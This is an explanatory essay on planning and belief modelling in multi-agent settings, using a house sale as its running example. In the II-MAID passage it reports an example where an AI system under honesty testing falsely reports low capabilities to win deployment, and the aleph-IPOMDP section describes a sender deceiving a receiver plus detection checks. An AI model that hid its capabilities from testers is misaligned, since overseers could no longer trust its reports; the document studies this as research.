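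The problem is also easier when new evidence quickly outweighs a poor starting belief. A policy that uses only the most recent observations can then do nearly as well as one that uses all of them. This may be true for a robot that passes a landmark every minute. The AI advising the buyer gets only a handful of replies from the seller, so its starting belief still strongly affects its prediction.

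All these planners also need an accurate simulator of the problem. If its probabilities are wrong, more simulations give a more precise answer to the wrong problem. Engineers can measure how often a robot's wheels slip or its sensor fails, but it is much harder to measure how often this seller would refuse £380,000.

### When the hidden thing is a person

Some applications of POMDPs already involve people. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) mentions spoken dialogue systems, human-robot interaction and medical treatment planning. A designer can keep such a problem manageable by representing only a few facts about the person. A telephone booking system, for example, might treat the caller's destination as the hidden state and the speech recogniser's output as the observation. Its designer has to list the possible cities but can leave out the caller's reasons for travelling.

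Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, point out that an ordinary POMDP has to treat other agents' actions as noise in the environment. They illustrate this with a version of the tiger problem in which somebody else may open a door. On each turn, each door has a 10 per cent chance of being opened this way, and the tiger then moves to a random place. The first growl the agent hears is less useful by the time it hears the second, because the tiger may have moved in between. Two growls from the same side therefore give a belief of about 0.95 about where the tiger is, compared with 0.97 when nobody else can open a door. Even if the other person always opens the left-hand door, the agent can't learn this from experience, because the probabilities in its model are fixed.

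*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct if their policies stay fixed, but fails if they are learning at the same time. Even a seller with a fixed policy is hard to represent, because her actions depend on what she has observed. Two sellers with the same policy will respond differently to an offer of £380,000 if another bidder phoned one of them that morning.

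The state therefore has to include what the seller has seen. Suppose that each day she receives another offer, a call from her agent, a viewing request, or nothing. Over ten days this gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories, as many as there were states with twenty yes-or-no facts. The AI has to combine these with the possible conditions of the wall and everything else it doesn't know. Some of what she has seen also changes what she believes about the buyer, which adds the problem of beliefs about beliefs.

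In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework, the hidden state consists of the physical state and a model of the other agent. This model contains the agent's history of observations, a function that turns histories into probabilities of actions, and a description of how the agent gets its observations. The function can be any that a computer could calculate, so there are infinitely many possibilities, and a designer who uses the framework has to choose a limited set of them.

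In the tiger problem, the agent knows there are exactly two possible states. Kaelbling and colleagues assume more generally that the planner has a "complete and correct model" of how the world works. Nobody can give the AI such a model of the seller. The belief update can't correct an incomplete list of states, because it only moves probability between states already on the list.

The earlier example of the evasive seller shows what can go wrong. One evasive answer raised the chance that she knew of damp from 15 to about 59 per cent. If she dodges a second question, and the answers are independent given what she knows, the chance rises to about 92 per cent.

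Suppose there was also a 10 per cent chance that she knew nothing of the damp but was hiding a boundary dispute with a neighbour, which would make her equally evasive. The chance that she knows of damp is then about 44 per cent after one evasive answer and 57 per cent after two, and it never goes above 60 per cent however many questions she dodges. If the AI doesn't consider the dispute, it becomes almost certain that she knows of damp as she keeps dodging questions. A designer could add a state for "some other reason", but the AI would still need a probability that a seller in that state dodges a question, and nobody has thought of what those reasons might be.

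## Beliefs about beliefs and the cost of each added level

The buyer and the seller have each seen things that the other hasn't. He may have read a survey, and she may have taken a call from another bidder. If they had seen the same things and started from the same probabilities, either of them could work out what the other believed. Because their observations differ, the AI has to estimate what the seller has seen to predict her next move. She is making the same kind of estimate about the buyer, so the AI also has to estimate what she believes about his beliefs.

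*On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) shows how these layers build up with an example from the battle of Waterloo. The Duke of Wellington sends Marshal Blücher a message saying that he wants to attack at dawn. When the message arrives, Blücher knows the plan, but Wellington doesn't know that Blücher knows it. When Blücher's reply arrives, Wellington knows that Blücher knows, but Blücher doesn't know that Wellington knows this. Each message adds only one layer of knowledge. If Wellington had announced the plan with Blücher in the room, they would have had every layer at once.

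### Teams that plan together and act apart

Private observation makes planning harder even for people who want the same thing. A decentralised POMDP (DEC-POMDP) describes a team whose members share one reward but choose their own actions and receive their own observations. In an example from *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004), two robots must meet on a grid as soon as possible, although neither can see the other and any move may fail. They can plan together beforehand, knowing all the probabilities. Once they set off, each follows its own policy, based only on where it has been so far.

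If the members of a team could pool their observations at every step, they would amount to a single agent, and planning for them would in general be PSPACE-complete, as for other finite-horizon POMDPs. For the two robots it would even be in P, because together they would know exactly where both of them are. Without pooling, the general problem is NEXP-complete. Bernstein and colleagues proved this with a tiling puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a square grid under rules about which types can go side by side or one above the other. Computer scientists already knew that this puzzle is NEXP-complete if the grid's width is written in binary, because a few digits can then describe an enormous grid.

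Bernstein and colleagues turned the puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and tells each agent one of them. Each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing which square the other has. The team loses a point if the two answers break a rule, for example if neighbouring squares get tiles that don't match, or if both agents get the same square and name different tiles. The team can be sure of never losing a point only if both agents follow the same complete tiling. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the environment needs only 40 random bits to pick the two squares, but each agent's policy has to cover more than a million squares. If the agents could compare squares before answering, they would only have to find two tiles that fit together.

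Bernstein and colleagues expect that any exact algorithm will need doubly exponential time in the worst case. For an input of size n = 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024, while the doubly exponential 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits.

Some teams are much easier to plan for than others. Goldman and Zilberstein identify classes of DEC-POMDP whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P. In the simplest case, neither agent affects what happens to the other or what the other sees, and the team's reward is the sum of the agents' separate rewards, so a planner can solve one problem per agent. Allowing the agents to exchange messages did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. They also cite a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best plan is as hard in general as finding it.

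This analysis assumes a central planner who writes the policy of every member of a cooperating team, but the AI can't write the seller's policy. Garrido-Merchán points out that a DEC-POMDP is the same as a partially observable game in which all players receive the same payoff. Once the payoffs differ, as the buyer's and seller's do, "the best joint plan" no longer has a single meaning, so the NEXP result doesn't measure how hard the seller is to predict. It does show that private observation can make planning much harder even when nobody has a reason to hide anything.

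### Building a model of the seller from the bottom up

The AI controls one side of the sale and has to predict the other, which is the situation I-POMDPs describe. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build I-POMDPs in levels. A level-0 agent has an ordinary POMDP, with beliefs only about the physical facts, and treats other people's actions as noise with fixed probabilities. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical facts and about which level-0 model describes the other agent. A level-2 agent also considers level-1 models, and so on.

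At any level, the list of possible models of the other agent can include what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call subintentional models, which predict actions without attributing beliefs or goals. One such model gives every action the same probability. Another, fictitious play, bases its predictions on how often the agent has taken each action. An intentional model, which corresponds to a type in Harsanyi's sense, attributes beliefs and preferences to the agent and assumes that the agent chooses rationally.

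A program can solve the levels one at a time, starting at the bottom. Each level-0 model is a POMDP, and its solution gives the probability of each action. Once those probabilities are filled in, a level-1 model is also a POMDP, and its solution gives the probabilities for level 2. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that agents can neither see nor directly change each other's models, so the buyer can change the seller's beliefs only by doing something the seller can observe.

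To update its beliefs, the AI has to work out how the seller's have changed. Call the AI i and the seller j. Let s be the physical state, m a model of the seller, and a the pair of actions that the two sides take. After an observation oᵢ, the new belief is

b′(s′, m′) = β × Σ b(s, m) × Pr(aⱼ | m) × T(s, a, s′) × Zᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) × Zⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) × τ(m, aⱼ, oⱼ, m′)

The sum runs over every earlier combination of s and m, every action aⱼ the seller might have taken, and every observation oⱼ she might have made. The factors are:

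- b(s, m), the probability the AI gave to that combination beforehand, such as a damp wall and a seller who thinks it is dry.
- Pr(aⱼ | m), the probability that a seller with model m takes action aⱼ. The AI has to solve her planning problem to find this.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the two actions change the physical state from s to s′.
- Zᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ), the probability of what the AI observed, such as an evasive answer.
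- Zⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ), the probability of what the seller may have observed, such as the buyer glancing at the back wall.
- τ(m, aⱼ, oⱼ, m′), which is 1 if that observation would change her model from m to m′, and 0 if it wouldn't.
- β, which makes the results add up to 1.

The belief update in an ordinary POMDP uses only the AI's earlier belief, T, Zᵢ and the scaling. Most of the extra computation here comes from Pr and τ. If the seller is also modelling the buyer, the AI calculates τ by running the same kind of update for the seller, one level down.

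### Two players and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the framework with a two-player tiger problem. Both players face the same two doors, and at each step each can listen or open one. A player who listens hears the growl with the same accuracy as before, and also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence. The creak or silence correctly indicates the other player's action 90 per cent of the time. If either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. A player's reward depends only on their own action and where the tiger is, so the other player matters only because they can move the tiger by opening a door.

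Two possible growls and three possible sounds from the doors give six possible observations instead of two. By the earlier formula, a policy for three steps now has 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 decision points instead of 7. With three actions, the number of policies rises from 3⁷, or 2,187, to 3⁴³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁰. As before, a planner that works backwards through the histories needs far less computation, because there are only 5,832 histories of actions and observations over three steps, up from 216 in the one-player problem.

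The belief update shows what one player can learn about the other. Suppose the first player has no idea where the tiger is and knows that the second player has no idea either. Someone in that position listens, so the first player can be sure that the second is listening. The first player hears a growl from the left and no creak. The probabilities are now:

| | Second player heard a growl from the left | Second player heard a growl from the right |
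|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 72.25% | 12.75% |
| Tiger on the right | 2.25% | 12.75% |

The first player is 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, but only 74.5 per cent sure that the second player thinks so too. If the first player hears a second growl from the left, they become 97 per cent sure about the tiger. But there is still only about a 70 per cent chance that the second player has also heard two growls from the left, and a 25.5 per cent chance that they have heard one from each side and are back where they started. This matters because a player who has heard two growls from the same side has good reason to open a door, which would move the tiger.

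A player who treats the other as noise can't make these distinctions. In the noisy version of the problem described earlier, each door had a fixed 10 per cent chance of opening. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi got this figure by assuming that the other player's belief was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With one action left, the other player opens one door if their belief is below 0.1, opens the other door if it is above 0.9, and otherwise listens. A level-1 player who starts with the same assumption about the other's belief can make a more specific prediction. After listening once and hearing a growl from the left but no creak from either door, with two steps left, this player gives the other a 96.6 per cent chance of listening, a 2.5 per cent chance of opening the right-hand door, and a 0.9 per cent chance of opening the left-hand one.

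These better predictions raised the average reward in two- and three-step games, but not in one-step games. However, the level-1 player in the example already knows the other player's preferences, how well they hear and how many steps they are planning for, and is uncertain only about what they believe. An AI would know none of this about a seller it had just met.

### What each level costs

Suppose an agent considers at most M models at each level. A level-1 agent has to solve M level-0 POMDPs to predict the other agent. A level-2 agent has to solve M level-1 models, each of which depends on M level-0 models, so it needs about M² solutions. An agent at level l needs about Mˡ. With ten models per level, this comes to 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. The numbers grow faster when more people are involved. If the buyer, the seller, her husband and the estate agent each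 consider ten models of each of the other three, the numbers become 30, 900 and 27,000.

These counts are upper limits, because they assume that every model has its own set of lower-level models. If all the models at a level used the same ten lower-level models, a program could solve each one once and reuse the answers, and level 3 would take about 30 solutions instead of 1,000. Complete sharing is unlikely, though, because a seller who has seen a surveyor in the garden will have different ideas about the buyer from one who hasn't.

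The number of models also grows over time. In the two-player tiger problem, the second player has one possible belief at the start, two after one growl and three after two growls. If the seller can have any of four private experiences each day, ten models of her could become 640 after three days. To keep only ten, a program has to merge or discard models, which makes its answer approximate.

If the numbers of levels and models are fixed, planning in an I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon and undecidable for an infinite one, as it is in a POMDP. The complexity doesn't rise to NEXP, as it does for the team planner, because an I-POMDP takes the other agent's behaviour from a model and works out one response at a time. The team planner has to find two policies that work well together when neither is known in advance. An I-POMDP is therefore easier to solve, but if none of its models resembles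 the seller, an exact solution still won't predict her well.

### The house sale at levels 0 to 3

The same £380,000 offer looks different at each level. The levels in this table are the AI's, so the seller it imagines is always one level lower.

| Level | How the AI represents the seller | POMDPs to solve, with 10 models per level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Her replies have fixed probabilities | 1 |
| 1 | She has beliefs about the wall and the market | 10 |
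| 2 | She also considers what the buyer knows | 100 |
| 3 | She also considers what the buyer thinks she knows | 1,000 |

At level 0, the AI might rely on the fact that 40 per cent of sellers accept an offer 5 per cent below the asking price. It makes the same prediction for every seller, whatever she knows about the wall.

At level 1, the AI considers ten possible sellers who differ in whether they know about the damp, how soon they have to move and the lowest price they will accept. Each compares the £380,000 offer with what she expects from waiting, without considering why the buyer chose that amount. She treats future buyers as a stream of offers with fixed probabilities. A seller who must move by June accepts, while one with plenty of time refuses. If the seller refuses, the AI learns something about which of the ten she is.

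At level 2, the seller wonders whether the buyer knows about the damp. Suppose she knows the wall is damp and thinks that half of all buyers have a survey before they make an offer. She believes that a buyer who had found damp would offer £380,000 only 30 per cent of the time, while one who hadn't looked would do so 60 per cent of the time. The offer then lowers her estimate that he has had a survey from 50 to 33 per cent, and she has to allow for a later survey leading him to renegotiate the price. To predict her reaction, the AI needs her estimates of these percentages, but nobody has measured them and she has probably never put numbers on them.

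At level 3, the AI allows for the possibility that the seller is choosing her answers with the buyer's conclusions in mind. In the earlier calculation, sellers who knew of damp dodged the question 80 per cent of the time and others 10 per cent. A seller might behave that way if she gave no thought to what the buyer would infer, but one who expected him to draw conclusions would try to answer smoothly. If she dodged no more often than sellers who didn't know of any damp, her answer would carry no information, and the chance that she knew would stay at 15 per cent. An AI that still used the old percentages would lower its estimate to about 4 per cent after a smooth answer.

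Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi warn that an agent can fail in this way against a more sophisticated opponent. An AI can also make the opposite mistake. If it expects careful strategy from a seller who is just embarrassed about her wall, it will ignore a useful clue. The best level therefore depends on how the seller thinks, and how many levels people use is an empirical question.

### Keeping track of who knows what

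The AI would have difficulty following the seller's beliefs even if it didn't have to plan anything. Dynamic epistemic logic covers this part of the problem alone, without probabilities or rewards. It represents a situation as a set of possible worlds and a record of which worlds each person can't rule out. It represents events in the same way, as a set of things that may have happened and a record of who can tell them apart.

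Suppose a surveyor hands the seller a report on whether a wall is damp, while the buyer watches from too far away to read it. Before this, the model had two possible worlds, one where the wall was damp and one where it was dry, and neither person could tell which was real. The model still has two worlds afterwards, but now the seller can tell them apart, the buyer can't, and both of them know this. If the buyer hadn't been sure that the paper was a survey report, the model would also have to include the possibility that the seller had learned nothing. It would then have four worlds, because the wall could be damp or dry whether or not she had learned anything. In general, the new worlds are all the pairs of an old world and an event that could have happened in it.

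Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, use this logic to study how hard it is to attribute beliefs. Given an initial situation and a series of events, the task is to decide whether a statement such as "the seller believes that the buyer knows about the damp" is true at the end. They prove that this task is PSPACE-complete. Aucher and Schwarzentruber had already proved this for a more general form of the logic, and had noted that checking such a statement is in P if no events occur. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the events.

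The proof by van de Pol and colleagues relies on a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula with a chain of "for every" and "there is some" conditions is true. They construct events that produce a group of worlds for each way of making the formula's variables true or false. "For every" then becomes "this person believes", since people believe whatever holds in all the worlds they can't rule out, and "there is some" becomes "this person considers it possible". Answering a question about nested beliefs in such a model therefore determines whether the formula is true.

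Limiting how many layers of belief the statement contains does not make the problem tractable. It is NP-hard even for statements with a single layer, such as "the seller believes the wall is damp". It also remains NP-hard when the number of people, the length of the statement and the number of possibilities per event are all small constants, as long as the number of events and the number of relevant facts can grow.

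The only helpful restriction they found is keeping both the number of events and the number of possibilities within each event small. If there are u events with at most e possibilities each, the running time is at most eᵘ multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. A published formalisation of false-belief tests such as the Sally–Anne test needed at most four possibilities per event. With four possibilities per event, eᵘ is 64 for three events and about 10¹² for twenty.

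Limiting the layers helps in an I-POMDP because it limits the model itself. It doesn't help in the logic, where the limit applies only to the statement and the possible worlds still contain everybody's beliefs at every layer. A program can therefore need an enormous model to answer a simple question about what one person believes. Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that their results don't explain why people find higher layers difficult, and suggest limited working memory as another possible reason.

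*On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard with only two people and three yes-or-no facts. This is true even if every event is like the handing over of the surveyor's report, where everyone knows who has learned the answer but only some learn what it is. But a program can process any number of public announcements in polynomial time. The problem is also in P when there is only one person, the model specifies which world and which events are real, and the events don't change any physical facts.

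Both sides of a house sale see every offer and reply, so much of the sale is public between them. A public event has only one possibility, so it adds no worlds. If nine of twelve events are public and the other three have four possibilities each, the number of worlds grows by a factor of at most 64. Van de Pol and colleagues treat the number of events and possibilities in everyday life as an open empirical question, and point out that it isn't obvious what should count as one event. The logic takes the list of possible events as given, so it can't help an AI that hasn't thought of the phone call the seller received.

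### When the two sides have different pictures of the situation

Harsanyi's method assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities from which the players' types are drawn. But people in a negotiation may not agree about what kind of negotiation they are in. Suppose the buyer is a developer who doesn't care about the damp because he plans to demolish the house. The seller has never considered this possibility, so she takes his £380,000 offer as a sign that he doesn't know about the damp.

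*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) offers a way to represent such cases. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what and what each agent sees before deciding. The seller's diagram has an arrow from the wall to the buyer's payoff that an accurate diagram would not have. An ordinary MAID assumes that everyone knows the correct diagram. An incomplete-information MAID, or II-MAID, contains a set of diagrams, each paired with the probability each agent assigns to every member of the set being true. One member is the actual situation. Because the beliefs attached to each diagram refer back to the same set, even two diagrams can describe unlimited layers of belief.

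In the main example, a person tests an AI system for honesty before deciding whether to deploy it. The system has a 10 per cent chance of having high capabilities and otherwise has low capabilities, and it can report either. The tester can see its true level and wants to deploy it only if its report is honest. The system wants to be deployed, but it wrongly thinks that the tester can see only its report and is trying to screen out systems with high capabilities. It also thinks that the tester shares this view.

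No shared set of starting probabilities can produce these beliefs. In each of the model's two situations, the system assigns the true one a probability of zero. Shared starting probabilities would have to do the same, but the tester is certain of the true situation. Foxabbott and colleagues add that the usual notion of equilibrium works badly here. An II-MAID with finitely many diagrams and choices, in which agents remember what they have seen and done, always has a Nash equilibrium, where each agent's policy is the best reply to the others' given its own beliefs. But an equilibrium can require the system to expect the tester to act randomly, even though it believes the tester is rational.

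They therefore define a version with a limited number of layers and solve it from the bottom. At depth 0, an agent takes everyone else's policy as fixed, so it has an ordinary decision problem. Solving that problem replaces the agent's beliefs with a policy, which removes one layer, and they repeat this until they reach the actual situation. In the example, they first suppose that the system thinks the tester expects honest reports. The system then thinks the tester's best policy is to deploy whenever the report is "low", so its own best policy is always to report "low". The real tester expects this and deploys the system only when the report is true. As a result, a system with high capabilities hides them and doesn't get deployed.

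Like an I-POMDP, this method reasons from simpler models to more complex ones, but Foxabbott and colleagues stress that their agents can also disagree about the structure of the game. Somebody still has to write down each agent's diagram. To use the method on the seller, the AI would need to know that she thinks the buyer wants to live there. For each situation an agent may face, the agent must also give some probability to a diagram in which that situation could arise, since otherwise it has no basis for choosing an action there.

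The prediction can depend on the policy assumed at the lowest level. Suppose the system thinks the tester expects every system to report "low", whatever its capabilities. Suppose it also thinks that deploying is worth 1 to the tester if capabilities are low and −5 if they are high. With a 10 per cent chance of high capabilities, deploying after a report of "low" is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so the tester still deploys and the prediction doesn't change. If the chance were above one in six, the average would be negative, so the tester wouldn't deploy and the system would have no reason to hide its capabilities. Adding another level wouldn't remove the need for such an assumption, because the modeller would still have to choose a policy for the agent at the new lowest level.

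## Why two reasoners cannot fully model each other

If the AI and the seller could each work out exactly what the other will do, including everything the other works out about them, the AI wouldn't have to assume a policy for anyone at a lowest level. More computing time doesn't make this possible. A planning problem with a finite horizon has an exact solution, even if finding it takes far too long. But when two reasoners each try to predict the other exactly, there may be no solution, even in a game where each makes a single move.

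*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies to illustrate why two reasoners cannot fully model each other. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that never act at random, with unlimited time and a copy of each other's code. If the first program is going to choose heads and the second can predict this, the second will choose tails. But if the first can predict that, it will choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to choose heads. The same problem arises if we assume the first will choose tails.

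### Simulating a program that simulates its simulator

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. But if program A starts by running a copy of program B, and B starts by running a copy of A, the simulations nest without end and neither program ever chooses. To finish after simulating all of B, A would need more steps than B, and B would need more steps than A for the same reason, which is impossible. A time limit would end the loop, but a program that reached its limit would have to choose without having predicted the other's choice.

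A better method might predict a program without running it, for example by proving something about its code. The diagonal argument shows that no such method can work for every program:

1. Suppose a program P can take the code of any program and always finishes. Whenever that program outputs 0 or 1, P correctly predicts which.
2. Write a program D that runs P on D's own code and then outputs the opposite of P's prediction. A theorem of Kleene's guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.
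3. If P predicts 1, D outputs 0. If P predicts 0, D outputs 1.
4. P is wrong about D in both cases, so P can't exist.

The argument does not rule out one-sided prediction. A program can predict another program whose behavior doesn't depend on it, just by running that program. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Binmore, who wrote that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game. They add that a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program will ever finish, wouldn't help. A player with a halting oracle could predict an ordinary program, but in general it couldn't predict another player with one.

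### How a deeper reasoner can exploit a shallower one

An I-POMDP avoids the loop by having each agent model only agents at lower levels. As a result, an agent has no model of anyone who reasons as deeply as it does, or more deeply. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a deeper reasoner can take advantage of this limit and tests a defence.

Their main example is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has one unit of money and offers a receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. They split the money that way if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses.

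The receiver considers three kinds of sender, none of which has a model of the receiver. One kind makes offers at random. The other two bargain. They start with offers close to zero and raise them after a refusal, but one insists on keeping at least 10 per cent of the money and the other at least 50 per cent. The receiver uses the offers to infer which kind it has met. It refuses a bargainer's offers until they stop improving. It accepts whatever a random sender offers, because refusing achieves nothing.

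A sender that can simulate this receiver exploits that last rule. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargainer would be very unlikely to make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so a run of low ones doesn't rule it out. On average, the deceptive sender kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, depending on the smallest share it would settle for.

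The defence adds two checks on whether the sender's behaviour fits any of the three known kinds, but doesn't deepen the receiver's model. For the first check, the program simulates 200 sequences of offers from each kind and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression tool. A sequence that repeats the same low offer compresses much better than a varied one, so an unusual compression ratio is a warning sign. The second check compares the receiver's total earnings with the range it would expect from each kind of sender. For the rest of the game, the receiver rules out any kind that fails either check. Once it has ruled out all three, it refuses every further offer, which costs both players money. The deceptive sender can foresee this because it can simulate the checks too.

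In one setting that Alon and colleagues illustrate, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. The sender with the lower threshold still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and keep them high enough to pass. The best settings raised the receiver's average earnings against this sender from 0.1 to 0.2 per round. Talks with the sender that wanted at least half usually broke down early, and the receiver ended up with less than 0.1. Against that sender, the receiver came out ahead only with the loosest settings.

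The checks also raised false alarms about senders that really were random. The chance of a false alarm was below one half with the loosest settings and almost 1 with the strictest. Even loose settings lowered the receiver's average earnings with a random sender from about 0.5 to 0.4.

The agents were all simulated, and the receiver started with a complete list of the senders that weren't deceiving it. An AI advising a house buyer has no such list. If the seller's replies fit none of its models, she may be deceiving it, or the models may be poor, and Alon and colleagues acknowledge that either would set off the same alarm. Adding a level to the AI's model would expose this trick, but a seller who reasoned one level deeper than that might find another.

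### The grain of truth

The AI could try to get round this problem by learning the seller's policy from her behaviour. It would start with a long list of policies she might be following, give each a probability, and update those probabilities as she acts. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer proved that this works in an infinitely repeated game if each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability to the policies the others really follow, a condition called the *grain of truth*. If every player then acts optimally on their beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where eventually nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing policy.

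The initial probability can be very small. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper limit on total prediction error proportional to log(1/w), where w is the probability the learner first gave to the truth. The limit is therefore only twice as high for a truth that starts at one in a million as for one that starts at one in a thousand. The result gives no limit if w is zero, as it is for any policy missing from the list.

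Drawing up the list is the hard part, because if both players choose their best policy given their beliefs, each one's list has to include policies that are best replies to beliefs like its own. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of such a list. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate. Suppose the list contains the policy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect for ever" for every t, along with a version with no set round for defecting. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these policies, its best reply is also on the list.

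Adding just one familiar policy, tit-for-tat, can leave the list without a player's best reply. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected might therefore try cooperating again, in case the other is playing tit-for-tat and will forgive. No policy on the list tests the other player in this way.

Adding the missing reply doesn't help. Meulemans and colleagues explain that when the second player's list gains a new policy for the first player, the second player's beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. That new best policy may be missing from the first player's list. Adding it there changes the first player's beliefs, and so on. A solution requires a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs about the policies on it. Any Nash equilibrium gives a trivial solution, in which each player is certain of the other's policy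 from the start and has nothing to learn.

Finding a large and varied list of this kind is the *grain-of-truth problem*. Nachbar, in 1997 and 2005, and Foster and Young, in 2001, proved that such a list cannot have certain desirable properties all at once. Even a very long list can fail. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that an ordinary program could generate. But no ordinary program can carry out AIXI's own reasoning, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not on the first one's list.

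### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues escape the paradox by allowing some answers to be random. They imagine a device, a *reflective oracle*, that any program can query. A query names a program M and a probability p, and the oracle answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. M may query the same oracle while it runs. For programs that are certain to finish with 0 or 1, the rules are:

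- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program designed to contradict the oracle can query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is more than one half, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer no, which contradicts the assumption by making q zero. A value below one half leads to the opposite contradiction. But if q is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules then allow a random answer.

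Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows these rules for all such queries at once, and they use it to build agents. Suppose an agent has two actions, worth u₁ and u₀ on a scale from 0 to 1. It sets up a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and queries the oracle on whether that probability is above one half. If accepting an offer is worth 0.7 and refusing it 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent accepts. The two values may depend on what another agent does, and that agent may be choosing in the same way. Each agent only has to make one query, so this does not create an endless loop.

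Agents like this play a Nash equilibrium against one another. In Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time. Each models the other perfectly in the sense that it has the right probabilities, but it still can't tell which side the other will pick.

A game may have several equilibria, and each has an oracle that leads the agents to it. The agents' expectations are consistent because they all query the same oracle. A buyer and a seller have no shared device to settle what each should expect of the other.

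### From one game to learning

The 2015 agents don't learn about each other. Leike and colleagues added learning in 2016, with a class of policies that programs can follow if they have access to a reflective oracle. The class contains every computable policy. For a wide range of starting probabilities, it also contains best policies for players whose beliefs cover the whole class, so it has a grain of truth.

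Their agents may not know the rules of the game either, and then a grain of truth isn't enough. An agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best may avoid a harmless action forever because it wrongly believes the action would be disastrous. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The agents then experiment enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable game.

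In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper, which two of them helped write, didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which players know the game and act on their beliefs without Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such players also approach a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if their beliefs cover the class.

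The agents in both papers predict their surroundings but treat their own policy as separate. Meulemans and colleagues instead describe agents that also predict their own actions, as part of one "universe" that contains them and everyone else. They replace the reflective oracle with a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses include universes where agents use that same predictor. They prove that it exists and that its predictions converge to the truth in every universe among its hypotheses. They call the result "infinite-order theory of mind". Their approach requires all the agents to start with the same probabilities and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles avoid both restrictions, but they assign arbitrary probabilities to the output of programs that never finish.

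Predicting oneself can change what it makes sense to do. If two copies of the same agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both should defect under standard game theory. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will cooperate, because it expects the copy to cooperate if it does. An AI has much less reason to think this way about a house seller, who isn't a copy of it.

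### Why "limit-computable" doesn't mean usable

A reflective oracle isn't computable, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is *limit-computable*. This means that a program can make guesses that get closer and closer to the right answer, but nobody knows how close the current guess is. Wyeth and colleagues describe this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

Whether a program will ever finish is limit-computable in the same sense. A second program can guess "no", start running the first, and change its guess to "yes" if the first one finishes. Its guess is eventually right in every case. But while the guess is still "no", an observer can't tell whether it will change.

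The method for approximating a reflective oracle also requires far too much computation to run. At stage k, it searches tables of possible answers to the first k queries, with each answer's probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. At stage 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible tables, even though each covers only ten queries and the method tests it by running the relevant programs for just ten steps. Leike and colleagues call their results "purely theoretical", and Wyeth and colleagues use computability only as a conceptual tool for solving a problem in game theory.

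### When the other reasoner is a person

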